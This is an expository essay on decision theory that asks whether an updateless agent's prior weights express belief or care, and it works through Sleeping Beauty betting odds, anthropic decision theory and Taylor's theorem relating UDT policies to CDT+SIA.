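The ordinary view is that only one world is real. Dai adds that most possible worlds are lifeless, so anyone who holds this view must think we were very lucky that the real one contains life. If all worlds are real and weights express beliefs about which one I am in, luck is no longer a problem, but infinitely many worlds can't have equal weights, for the same reason that the halvings in the cube factory can't.

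People who think that worlds differ in how real they are sometimes speak of "reality fluid". *Tegmark's Vast Math* raises a difficulty for this view. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists, but he also seems to need a measure over the structures to prefer some actions to others. The mathematical descriptions don't contain that measure, so it is extra "baggage", much like a label marking one structure as the one that exists.

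Dai leaned towards reading the weights as care, because arbitrary weights are least of a problem on that reading and because it fits UDT. He also saw that it could be described less flatteringly as adding another hard problem to those already labelled "values", where it may never be solved. In 2014 he said he was still unsure it was right.

### What it means to care more about a world

Scott Garrabrant, who adopts the caring reading, explains it in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone who knows this cares nine times as much about the worlds where it lands heads as about the worlds where it lands tails. She would therefore rather get a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, but this does not mean that she wants it to land heads.

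She would also choose $1 on heads over $8 on tails, since 0.9 is more than 0.8, but she would prefer $10 on tails to either. Similarly, a farmer who gives a weight of 0.9 to a dry summer can hope for rain and still spend his savings on irrigation. His hope depends on his utilities for wet and dry summers. The weight determines how much an improvement to a dry summer counts compared with an equal improvement to a wet one.

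### Why choices cannot separate belief from care

Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B, and two people, Ada and Ben, who can each win money in either.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What $10 is worth to Ada | 10 | 10 |
| Ben's weight | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| What $10 is worth to Ben | 25 | 6.25 |

Multiplying each weight by the utility below it gives 5 every time. If utility is proportional to money, a policy that earns x dollars in A and y dollars in B is worth 0.5x + 0.5y to both people, so they rank all policies the same way. More generally, multiplying a world's weight by any positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged if we divide all the utilities in that world by the same factor. Rescaling all the weights together so that they sum to 1 also leaves it unchanged. The weighted sum in Dai's 2009 algorithm allows a different factor for each world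 because it gives each world its own utility function.

Further evidence would not lead Ada and Ben to choose differently, because if an observation rules out some worlds, both drop the same terms from their sums. Ben would be happier to hear that world A is actual, while Ada would not mind either way, but neither can make a world actual.

Leonard Savage's theory nevertheless extracts a single probability function from an agent's choices, as Hilary Greaves describes in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. The agent is uncertain only about states, and only consequences have value. Suppose she prefers $10 to nothing and has to choose between "$10 if A, nothing if B" and "$10 if B, nothing if A". If she prefers the first deal, Savage infers that she considers A more probable than B. He proves that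 if she makes enough comparisons like this and her preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit.

The inference works only if $10 is worth the same to her in both states. Ada and Ben are both indifferent between the two deals, so Savage's method would assign both of them a probability of 1/2 for A, which is wrong for Ben. Similarly, suppose a woman thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job, and a dollar would be worth four times as much to her if she did. She is then indifferent between $10 if she loses the job and $10 if she keeps it, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Someone who assumed a dollar was worth the same to her either way would conclude she put the chance at 50%.

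We could describe the prize more precisely, as "$10 after losing my job", so that its value no longer varies. But Savage's comparison requires offering the same prize in both worlds, and nobody can give her that prize in a world where she keeps the job. His assumption is reasonable for small bets on the weather but much harder to defend for complete possible worlds, which can differ in everything that makes money worth having.

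The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't separate states from consequences. Its agent ranks events by how much it would welcome the news that they were true. Bolker (1998) gives the central condition in *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a talk. If A and B cannot both happen and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. Ranking each event by expected utility given that event satisfies this condition.

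Even a complete ranking of this kind leaves probability and utility partly undetermined. Each event can be drawn as an arrow whose horizontal part is the event's probability and whose vertical part is that probability times the event's utility, so the arrow's slope is the utility. Placing the arrows for two incompatible events end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other". A *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation* turns all the arrows through the same angle. They still add up correctly, and their slopes keep the same order as long as none of them reaches the vertical. The new horizontal parts, rescaled to sum to 1, can therefore serve as probabilities and the new slopes as utilities.

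Here is an example with three worlds and a clockwise turn of about 37 degrees.

| World | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| Bad | 0.20 | −1 | 0.05 | −7 |

Before the turn, the news "good or middling" is worth 0.25 and "middling or bad" is worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth about −0.42 and −1.23. Each keeps its place in the ranking, so we can describe the same agent either as fairly pessimistic but calm about the bad world, or as optimistic but very afraid of it.

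The rotation allows less freedom than the case of Ada and Ben, because it preserves the agent's attitude to news as well as its choices among policies. It also changes probabilities and utilities together, so an agent that took its probabilities from the right-hand side of the table and its utilities from the left would have different preferences. Demski discusses the rotation in *Probability is real and value is complex*. He later said that much of the point, for him, was practical: we can think of agents as having an expected value for everything without supposing an underlying utility function.

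### What depends on the split

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai considers why the split between beliefs and values matters if an agent's choices don't determine it. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values cannot. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's mistaken beliefs with correct ones, while treating their values with much more respect.

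Suppose such an AI knows that worlds A and B are equally likely, so it has nothing to correct in Ada. If it takes Ben's 1/5 and 4/5 to be beliefs, it changes them to 1/2 and 1/2 and leaves his utilities alone, and he then cares four times as much about $10 in A as about $10 in B. If it takes his weights to be values, it changes nothing. The AI could therefore end up carrying out very different instructions for two people who had always made the same choices.

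Vladimir Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions can represent an agent's preferences just as well as one probability function and one utility function, and that we can mix the two until neither clearly represents the agent's "beliefs". He commented on Dai's post that the choice of representation was not very interesting, since it does not change the agent's behaviour. Dai replied that the choice matters for Yudkowsky's proposal.

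Dai tentatively suggests that humans separate probability from utility because it is convenient. An agent with two probability functions would have to update both, while an agent with one probability function and one utility function has half as much updating to do. People who share a prior can also tell each other their conclusions without passing on all the evidence, so evolution may have moved as many of our differences as possible into utility. These are good reasons to keep some set of weights separate and common to everyone, but they don't show that the weights are beliefs.

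### Why care suits an agent that does not update

In the standard model, which Wolfgang Schwarz presents in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person's credences change as she conditions on what she senses. The model represents what she ultimately cares about separately. Learning that a restaurant has closed gives her a reason to stop walking towards it, but it doesn't make her value good food less.

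The weights in UDT stay the same when evidence comes in, so they behave more like ultimate values than like credences. If the weights are beliefs, an agent that has seen heads and still gives tails a weight of 1/2 appears to be ignoring the evidence when it pays Omega. If the weights are care, the agent can be certain that it is in the heads world and still pay, because it cares as much about what happens in the tails world as it did before the toss. Similarly, a person can send money to a country she knows she will never visit because she cares about what happens there.

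The comparison with a foreign country assumes that the tails world is real, as it is in Dai's version of the caring reading. Garrabrant drops that assumption. In 2014 he published an imaginary conversation about creatures in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. One speaker hopes that the creatures will survive a crisis. She keeps hoping after she learns that nobody will ever tell her the result, and even that the computer run has been cancelled, because her hope is about what the rule would lead to. She cares much less once she hears that the rule takes millions of bits to describe. Garrabrant holds that there is no fact about which worlds exist or how much they exist, only preferences about them, and his own favour simple worlds.

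One commenter didn't share those preferences and could not see why people in complicated worlds should matter less. Such worlds might be less beautiful, but he thought he ought to help the people in them if he could. If the weights are beliefs, an agent neglects these people because they probably don't exist, which is easier to say than that they matter little.

The researcher Benja Fallenstein described updating in terms of care. In this view, an agent that updates is indifferent to what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, rather than ruling those worlds out. If the agent's choices don't affect whether it exists, this leads to the same decisions as Bayes' rule, because indifference and conditioning remove the same worlds from the expected utility calculation.

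Fallenstein doesn't recommend such indifference, and gives a case in which it leads to an absurd choice. Omega wakes a woman in the distant future and hands her a button that harms her if she presses it. Omega does this only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that she would press the button, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that she wouldn't. Her choice doesn't affect humanity's fate, so she obviously shouldn't press the button.

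Suppose a flourishing humanity adds 1,000 to her utility and pressing the button subtracts 1. Each fate has a weight of 1/2, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time. If she counts only the worlds in which she is holding the button, pressing is worth 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5 and not pressing is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so she presses. If she counts every world, humanity contributes 500 whatever she does, and pressing subtracts 0.5 on average.

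Fallenstein also points out that the indifferent agent needs a utility for not existing, which is not part of Bayesian updating. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. But if worlds without the agent always count as zero, the addition makes worlds with the agent more attractive. If Omega creates an agent only when it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, the indifferent agent presses whenever the resulting world is worth more than zero. Its choice then depends on where zero is set, which was supposed to be arbitrary.

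Dai suggested in reply that there might be a position between full indifference and full updatelessness. An agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist without ignoring them. Or its utility could have one part about others that stays fixed and another about itself that changes as it makes observations. He gave the example of a counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $100 after heads for the sake of $101 after tails. A fully updateless agent pays. An agent that multiplies the value of the other world by a factor d pays only if d is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With the original prize of $10,000, it pays if d is above 0.01. So an agent that cares half as much about worlds it isn't in would still pay in the standard problem, but would refuse most deals that were close to even.

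The right amount of updating then depends on what the agent values. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post about agents that update on facts about their own existence, similarly says that such updating might be correct for people with indexical values, meaning values that refer to the person who holds them. The commenter treats whether people ought to have such values as a separate question.

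### A parallel in quantum mechanics

The most careful defence of weights as care comes from the philosophy of physics. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, which is the square of its amplitude, a quantity in the theory's equations. These weights equal the probabilities given by the Born rule, the standard method for predicting measurements. But it isn't obvious what a probability could be when every outcome is certain to happen.

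Some of Everett's defenders say that a person about to make a measurement should still feel uncertain, since she can't know which outcome she will see. Greaves argues that there is no fact for her to be uncertain about. If Alice measures a particle's spin, she already knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and she knows how each is related to her.

She still needs a way to weigh her successors' interests. In one of Greaves's examples, someone can sign a form before a spin measurement. If he signs, his spin-up successor has to eat olives, which he hates, and his spin-down successor gets chocolate. If he doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose olives are worth −1, nothing is worth 0 and chocolate is worth 1. If the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Greaves says he signs because he cares more about his spin-down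 successor, not because he thinks he is more likely to become that successor.

Greaves also argues that care of this kind can fill some of the roles that probability has in science. Suppose the amount someone cares about a branch sets the odds at which she will bet on its outcome. If she revises her confidence in a theory in a way that breaks Bayes' rule, she can be led to accept bets that lose money on every branch. She should therefore treat results from high-weight branches as evidence for the theory. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who insists that the results are irrelevant to the theory and leaves her confidence unchanged.

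The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace tried to prove that rationality requires caring about branches in proportion to their weights. They assume that an agent doesn't mind how a measurement is carried out. Greaves thinks this assumption loses its justification once the uncertainty is gone, because different methods can split the world into different numbers of branches, and someone might care about that. She rejects the alternative of caring equally about every branch, because branches have no definite number. She thinks we may have to accept as a basic principle that a rational person cares in proportion to branch weight. She compares this to caring about one's own future. If being the same person over time is only a matter of memory and causal connection, no argument forces anyone to care about the future person connected to them in this way, but nearly everyone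 thinks it rational to do so.

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), the philosopher Huw Price replies that nothing obliges anyone to care in those proportions. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, and the small risk that the operation goes wrong doesn't put him off. Then he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with none. Price finds this disturbing, even when told that the other ward is on a branch with a very low weight.

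Price's explanation is that people ordinarily ignore an improbable victim because they are confident that the victim won't exist. On Everett's view the victim certainly will exist, and suffering on a low-weight branch "is real pain, despite its weight". Greaves had suggested saying that there is less of a low-weight successor, though that successor is fully real. Price can't see why his concern for someone should depend on how much of that person there is.

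Price also questions the weighted sum. He asks whether it would be better to leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, yet many people would call it worse because it is unfair. Greaves replied at a 2007 conference that dividing goods among different people is a different problem, because on Everett's view all the recipients are oneself. Price thinks this makes no difference, because what matters is what the decision-maker cares about when deciding.

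Dai can accept part of this objection. He never said that rationality fixes the weights, and a reading on which nothing obliges an agent to care in particular proportions is roughly what he wanted. But he can say less than Greaves about where the weights come from. Hers come from physics and apply to people who remember being her. The worlds in a UDT agent's prior need not share a past, and some may contain nobody like the agent.

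Price's point about fairness is more awkward for UDT. The independence axiom seemed reasonable on the assumption that only one world is actual. If all the worlds are real, an agent may well want none of them to be terrible, or want the benefits spread evenly. A weighted sum of utilities cannot represent such a preference, nor can it represent the wish for a symphony to survive somewhere. The caring reading therefore weakens the case for the independence axiom, which is one of the reasons for having weights at all, even though it gives an agent a reason to keep its weights when evidence comes in.

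### What belief seems to add

Most people would say that they expect things and don't only care about them. In Garrabrant's dialogue, the sceptical speaker objects that someone who only cares more about simple worlds doesn't anticipate seeing simple things. The other speaker answers that she cares more about her actions in the cases where she sees simple things, so she prepares for those cases. She asks how that differs from anticipation. The sceptic feels there is a difference but can't put it into words.

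Surprise is one place where reading the weights as care may differ from reading them as belief. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.999 to worlds in which a coin is fair and 0.001 to worlds in which it has two heads, and then sees it land heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, so among the worlds where she would see such a run, those with a two-headed coin have about a thousand times as much weight as the others. Her best policy after 20 heads is to examine the coin and refuse to bet on tails, so she does everything a surprised person would do. But the caring reading leaves out her sense that she expected something else and was wrong. On that reading, we can say only that she had made few preparations for this case.

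One might answer that the sense of having expected something isn't worth saving. Dai is willing to treat anticipation as an accidental by-product of human evolution, though in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* he is careful not to claim the same about the whole distinction between beliefs and values. Demski, by contrast, said in response to Garrabrant's dialogue that he would change what he cared about if he discovered that "existence" had no meaning. This suggests that his present concerns rely on a belief that some things exist and others don't.

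A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* worried that the caring reading would blur another distinction, between being nearly certain that miracles never happen and thinking that they happen once every 100 weeks. The caring reading can preserve this distinction because the weights attach to whole worlds. Suppose one person gives 0.99 to worlds without miracles and 0.01 to worlds with a miracle every week, while another gives all her weight to worlds in which each week has an independent 1% chance of a miracle. They will accept the same bets on next week. If a miracle then occurs, the first will bet everything on another the week after, while the second will still want odds of 99 to 1.

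Another commenter gave the example of a student who has a 60% chance of passing a history test if he doesn't study and an 80% chance if he does. The student can't work out how much studying helps from his wish to pass. A defender of the caring reading can turn these chances into weights on worlds: 0.6 for worlds where he passes anyway, 0.2 for worlds where he passes only if he studies, and 0.2 for worlds where he fails regardless. But it is strange to describe the first 0.2 as how much he cares about worlds where studying works. It looks like something he could find out or be wrong about.

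Garrabrant tries to deal with this in his account of mistaken beliefs. He distinguishes *terminal* beliefs, the weights a person gives to worlds for their own sake, from *instrumental* beliefs, which the person holds because they seem to follow from the terminal ones. He models the distinction on the one between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. Someone who takes a useless medicine to get healthy has made a mistake, even if there is nothing wrong with wanting to be healthy. Similarly, an instrumental belief is wrong if it doesn't follow from the person's terminal beliefs.

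Garrabrant imagines a reader who assumes that the biased coin lands heads half the time. The reader's terminal belief is some form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which suggests that the coin will behave as coins usually do. But the reader has overlooked that Garrabrant chose this coin for a thought experiment about unfair coins. The 50% estimate is therefore a mistake by the reader's own standards, and we can call it one without claiming that Occam's razor is true.

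This works for errors of reasoning, and the student's 20% is presumably instrumental too, since he worked it out from more general assumptions and his memory of earlier tests. It works less well for people who reason perfectly from poor information. Someone with no reason to suspect the coin is biased should say 50%, and we would ordinarily call that reasonable but inaccurate. In Garrabrant's terms, nothing is wrong with it. Garrabrant could still say that "this coin lands heads 90% of the time" is true in some worlds and false in others, regardless of what anyone cares about, but he gives up the idea that the weights themselves can be more or less accurate.

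Terminal beliefs cannot be mistaken. A commenter asked Garrabrant about a person who cares only about universes in which God exists. He replied that, if this person's idea of God is consistent, she should act on the assumption that God exists, and that there is no sense in which she is objectively wrong. Someone who thinks only one world is real can disagree, because her assumption is false if that world has no God. Garrabrant does not think there is a single world she has to get right. His reply follows from his premises, but many people will see it as a reason to doubt them.

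Even Garrabrant doesn't replace all probabilities with care. Asked whether he cared as much about worlds where the 10,000th digit of π is 3 as about worlds where it is 7, he said he still used ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about mathematics, at least for now. He was open to the idea that logically inconsistent universes exist, in which case he would treat this uncertainty as care too. Another LessWrong commenter thought people already care in this way. Most people would pay a penny to save their families if some remote digit of π that nobody has calculated turned out to be even, and another penny to save them if it turned out to be odd, though they know one of these cases is impossible.

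## Recovering betting odds about where one is

The absent-minded driver can carry out his plan without assigning a probability to being at either junction. If someone asks him for one, he can work out from his policy the odds at which he would bet. Sleeping Beauty, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000, is the usual test of what such odds mean.

On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday either way. If the coin lands heads, they let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this but can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

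### Halfers and thirders

*Halfers* say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and so learns nothing about the coin by waking. *Thirders* say it is 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. They give probability 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings.

Halfers disagree about what probability she should give heads if she then learns that it is Monday. The philosopher David Lewis gave 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking. Ruling out Tuesday then raises the probability of heads to 2/3, and Draper and Pust pointed out that this can cost her money. On Sunday, she accepts an even bet that wins $5 on tails and loses $5 on heads. On Monday, after learning the day, she accepts a bet that wins $4 on heads and loses $8 on tails, which is fair at 2/3. In total, she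 loses $1 on heads and $3 on tails. *Double halfers* avoid this loss by staying at 1/2 when they learn the day.

Thirders have to explain how a waking that Beauty was sure to have can be evidence. Milano's *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (2018) starts by giving each of the four combinations of coin and day a weight of 1/4. Being awake rules out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves 1/3 for heads. This result depends on how much weight Beauty gives to a day she sleeps through. If a fraction α of the heads weight goes to Monday, the probability of heads on waking is α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 when α is 1/2 and 1/2 when α is 1. Milano accepts that halfers can describe their view consistently by choosing a different α. Milano and Perea's later treatment of the driver is similar and has the same difficulty.

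Ackermans (2026) argues in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that if Beauty dreams, her probability of heads should be 1/2 during the dream and fall when she learns that someone has woken her.

### Three payoff rules

A UDT agent can decide how to bet without taking a side. She compares policies as they look on Sunday, knowing she will make the same choice at both wakings if the coin lands tails. Suppose a ticket costs q dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed heads.

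If she can buy a ticket at every waking, a policy of buying gains 1 − q after heads and loses 2q after tails. Its expected value is

½(1 − q) − ½(2q) = ½ − 3q/2,

which is zero at q = 1/3. She bets like a thirder. The driver ran into trouble when he averaged over junction visits, because his policy affected how many visits there were. Beauty wakes 1.5 times on average whatever she does, so averaging over wakings doesn't distort her choice.

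If only one ticket counts per experiment, however often she agrees to buy it, she gains 1 − q after heads and loses q after tails. The expected value is ½ − q, so she is indifferent at q = ½.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or to receive one if a fresh random draw succeeds, which it does with probability p. The value of p at which she is indifferent should then be her probability of heads. But suppose that eating a chocolate twice and forgetting it is no better than eating it once. Choosing heads gives her the experience with probability 1/2. Choosing the draw gives her one attempt after heads and two after tails, so she is indifferent when

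½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²).

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The answer is 1/3 if the second chocolate is worth as much as the first, and about 0.354 if it is worth half as much.

The 0.382 also depends on making a separate draw at each waking. If a single draw covered the whole experiment, choosing it would give her the experience with probability p after either result, and she would be indifferent at p = 1/2.

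When Beauty's winnings compound, by contrast, her bets again match a probability of 1/3 for heads. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, considers a Beauty who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible and sizes her bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, she might stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, without seeing her balance. Her expected log growth per experiment is ½ log(1 − f) + ½ × 2 log(1 + f), which is greatest at f = 1/3. A Kelly bettor who thinks tails has a probability of 2/3 would stake the same fraction. One who thought it was 1/2 would stake nothing and miss out on growth of nearly 9% per experiment.

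### Whether the odds are a probability

Matolcsi concludes that the odds depend on a value judgement as well as on the coin. He thinks two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which puts his odds between 0.333 and 0.382. He also considers prizes that Beauty would value for their own sake, such as a happy planet appearing far away. If two such planets are twice as good as one, the odds are again 1/3.

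Halfers can reply that the odds in a badly designed bet are not a probability. If a bet on an ordinary coin toss, with nobody put to sleep, doubled the customer's stake whenever the coin landed tails, a sensible customer would pay only a third of a dollar for a $1 ticket on heads. Nobody would conclude that heads had a probability of 1/3. The post *Beauty and the Bets* defends halfers in this way, denying that different betting schemes reveal different probabilities. A commenter on Matolcsi's post similarly separates the question of how likely something is from the question of which hypothetical bets would win.

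Milano objects that this separation would undermine a standard argument for having probabilities at all. If fair odds aren't based on rational probabilities, we need some other account of where they come from. In the blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends halfers differently, by arguing that a halfer who can be led into a sure loss need not be irrational.

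The reply seems right about betting odds, but it is hard to say what would measure the probability instead. One candidate is accuracy, and Schwarz (2025) investigates how Beauty should update to maximise expected accuracy, given that she is bound to lose information after tails. But measuring accuracy also requires a rule for counting awakenings. Suppose she assigns heads probability c and is penalised by the square of her error each time she wakes. Adding up the penalties gives an expected total of ½(1 − c)² + ½ × 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/3. Averaging them within each experiment gives ½(1 − c)² + ½c², which is lowest at c = 1/2. Rachael Briggs makes this comparison in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010).

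Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter either. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but this could mean half the wakings or half the experiments. A halfer can insist that experiments are the right unit, but a UDT agent doesn't need to decide which unit is right. She needs to know how each bet pays and how much she values the results.

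### Selfish and altruistic copies

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, develops this approach into a theory that uses no probabilities about where an agent is. He describes it as a version of UDT for problems about one's own existence and position. For identical agents, the theory relies on three principles.

1. An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future self will forget the commitment or have different preferences.
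2. Details outside the decision don't matter. If two problems present identical agents with identical choices, consequences and ordinary probabilities, the agents should decide in the same way. Armstrong's motivation is that Beauty shouldn't pay to get back her memories from before the experiment, since they wouldn't help her choose.
3. Details inside the decision don't matter either. If two problems have the same possible joint decisions, and each joint decision gives every agent the same utility, then the agents should decide in the same way.

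At every waking, Armstrong offers Beauty a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed *tails*. A price of £2/3 therefore corresponds to the thirder's odds, and £1/2 to the halfer's.

| What Beauty cares about | Value after heads | Value after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of her copies | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
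| Herself, identified physically | −x if she exists, otherwise 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, identified psychologically | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The first principle is enough for the first two rows. On Sunday, Beauty can work out which price is best and commit to it. The averaging Beauty treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people who make the same profit, so the second purchase doesn't increase the average profit.

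The selfish rows are easier to understand in a version of the problem where nobody exists before the coin toss. After tails, a machine creates Beauty and an identical person called Snow White. After heads, it creates only one of them, with equal chances. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care what happens in a heads world that contains only Snow White, so buying the coupon for x is worth ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) to her, which is zero at x = 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, so buying it is worth ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) to her, which is zero at x = 1/2. The two Beauties have the same evidence and would both call themselves selfish, but they disagree about who they are. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a reason to do so.

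The averaging Beauty's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she cares about n other people as well as her copies, the highest price she will pay is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 if there are no others, about 0.65 if there are ten, and approaches 2/3 as n grows. Halfers who reason about observers in general have a similar problem, because their probabilities depend on which observers they include in the reference class.

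For agents that are not identical, Armstrong adds the idea of a *linking*, which is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, two similar players who believe "we will do the same thing" both cooperate, so the belief is correct. If they believe "we will do opposite things", they both defect, so the belief is false. An agent that follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. The theory still needs an agreed way to divide the gains between non-identical agents, and Armstrong doesn't claim that the theory is ideal.

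The values in the table concern how to count people *within* a world, so they don't support the view that prior weights express care. Every row gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2, which Armstrong takes from the coin. The two kinds of value can still be hard to tell apart from an agent's bets. A Beauty who pays at most $1/3 for a $1 ticket on heads at each waking might give heads a weight of 1/2 and add up her gains and losses across wakings, or she might give heads a weight of 1/3 and average them.

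### Matching a belief to a decision theory

Some philosophers want Beauty to assign a probability to heads when she wakes and to use it in choosing. Briggs shows that the right probability then depends on her decision theory. A causal Beauty counts only the gain or loss from the ticket she is buying now. An evidential Beauty treats her purchase as a sign that she also buys at the other waking, so she counts both losses if the coin landed tails. The four combinations of probability and decision theory give these results for a ticket that costs q and pays $1 on heads.

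| Beauty's view | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | ⅓(1 − q) − ⅔q | 1/3 |
| Evidential halfer | ½(1 − q) − ½(2q) | 1/3 |
| Causal halfer | ½(1 − q) − ½q | 1/2 |
| Evidential thirder | ⅓(1 − q) − ⅔(2q) | 1/5 |

The planning-optimal price is 1/3. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer each count the extra tails waking once, the first in the probability and the second in the loss. The causal halfer doesn't count it, and the evidential thirder counts it twice.

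Christopher Hitchcock had already found a way to exploit the causal halfer. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking, she accepts one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $5 however the coin lands. Briggs found a similar set of bets against the evidential thirder and proved that the other two combinations are safe. The proof assumes that Beauty is sure she will bet the same way at indistinguishable wakings, that accepting a bet tells her nothing about the coin, and that the bet has no effects except its payoff.

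Armstrong points out that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer generally act alike, so nobody can tell from Beauty's choices which she is.

Briggs nevertheless prefers the thirder's rule, because an irrelevant detail can change the halfer's answer. In an example by Michael Titelbaum, a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out the case where the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed heads in only one. A halfer who updates on having seen red paper at some waking therefore moves to 1/3, and would have done the same after seeing blue.

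The coloured paper also makes the evidential halfer bet at the wrong odds. Red and blue put her in different mental states, but she may still expect to make the same choice in both. If she does, she counts two losses after tails, and because she now gives heads a probability of 1/3, she will pay only 1/5. According to a comment by Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer showed that the good results for evidential agents fail when their choices after different observations are connected in this way. A UDT agent evaluates the whole policy of buying after either colour, so it will still pay 1/3.

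### From the best policy to local probabilities

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows that causal thirders do well in a much larger class of problems. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, which generalises the thirder's rule by giving more weight to worlds that contain more observers in one's position.

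Taylor considers an environment that moves from state to state until it reaches an end, which has a utility. In each state, the agent makes an observation and acts on it alone, with no memory of earlier ones. The expected number of steps must be finite. The driver's problem has this form, with two states that produce the same observation. Counterfactual mugging also has this form if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

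Let f(s) be the expected number of times the agent will be in state s under its policy. Let Q(s, a) be its expected utility if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy everywhere else. Taylor proves that if a policy is planning-optimal, every action it uses after a given observation has the highest possible value of

Σ f(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum covers the states that produce that observation. Dividing each f(s) by their total turns these numbers into the thirder's probabilities of being in each state. The actions are therefore ones that a causal agent with those probabilities could choose.

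To see why, suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from action a to action b after this observation. Each time it makes the observation in state s, it gains about ε(Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)). It is in that state f(s) times on average, so its expected utility from the start changes by about

ε Σ f(s) (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)).

The remaining terms are of order ε² and can't reverse the sign if ε is small enough. If b had a higher total than a, the shift would improve the policy, so the original policy could not have been planning-optimal.

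In counterfactual mugging, the agent that Omega asks for money is equally likely to be the real agent after heads or the copy after tails, so a causal agent expects to gain $4,950 by paying. This holds only if the copy cares about the real agent's money, which Taylor's setup guarantees by using one utility function throughout.

Piccione and Rubinstein had proved essentially the same result in 1997, as a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out. The theorem lets an agent use probabilities of location to work out how a small change in its policy would affect the policy's value. But these probabilities depend on the policy, so the agent can't use them to choose one from scratch.

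### Why the converse fails

The causal test changes only one choice at a time, so an inferior policy can pass it. For example, always asking for $10 passes the test in the game that pays only for matching answers.

Oesterheld showed in the comments that evidential agents can pass a stricter test, in that the best policy is also one that an evidential double halfer could choose. When an observation occurs several times in one course of events, the double halfer divides that course's weight equally among the occurrences. But the agent's choice applies to all of them, so adding up the shares restores the original weight. The result is the value of the policy judged from the start, divided by the chance of making the observation at all. The agent's actions after the observation can't affect that chance. Another commenter called the splitting a null operation, and Oesterheld agreed that it had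 no mathematical purpose.

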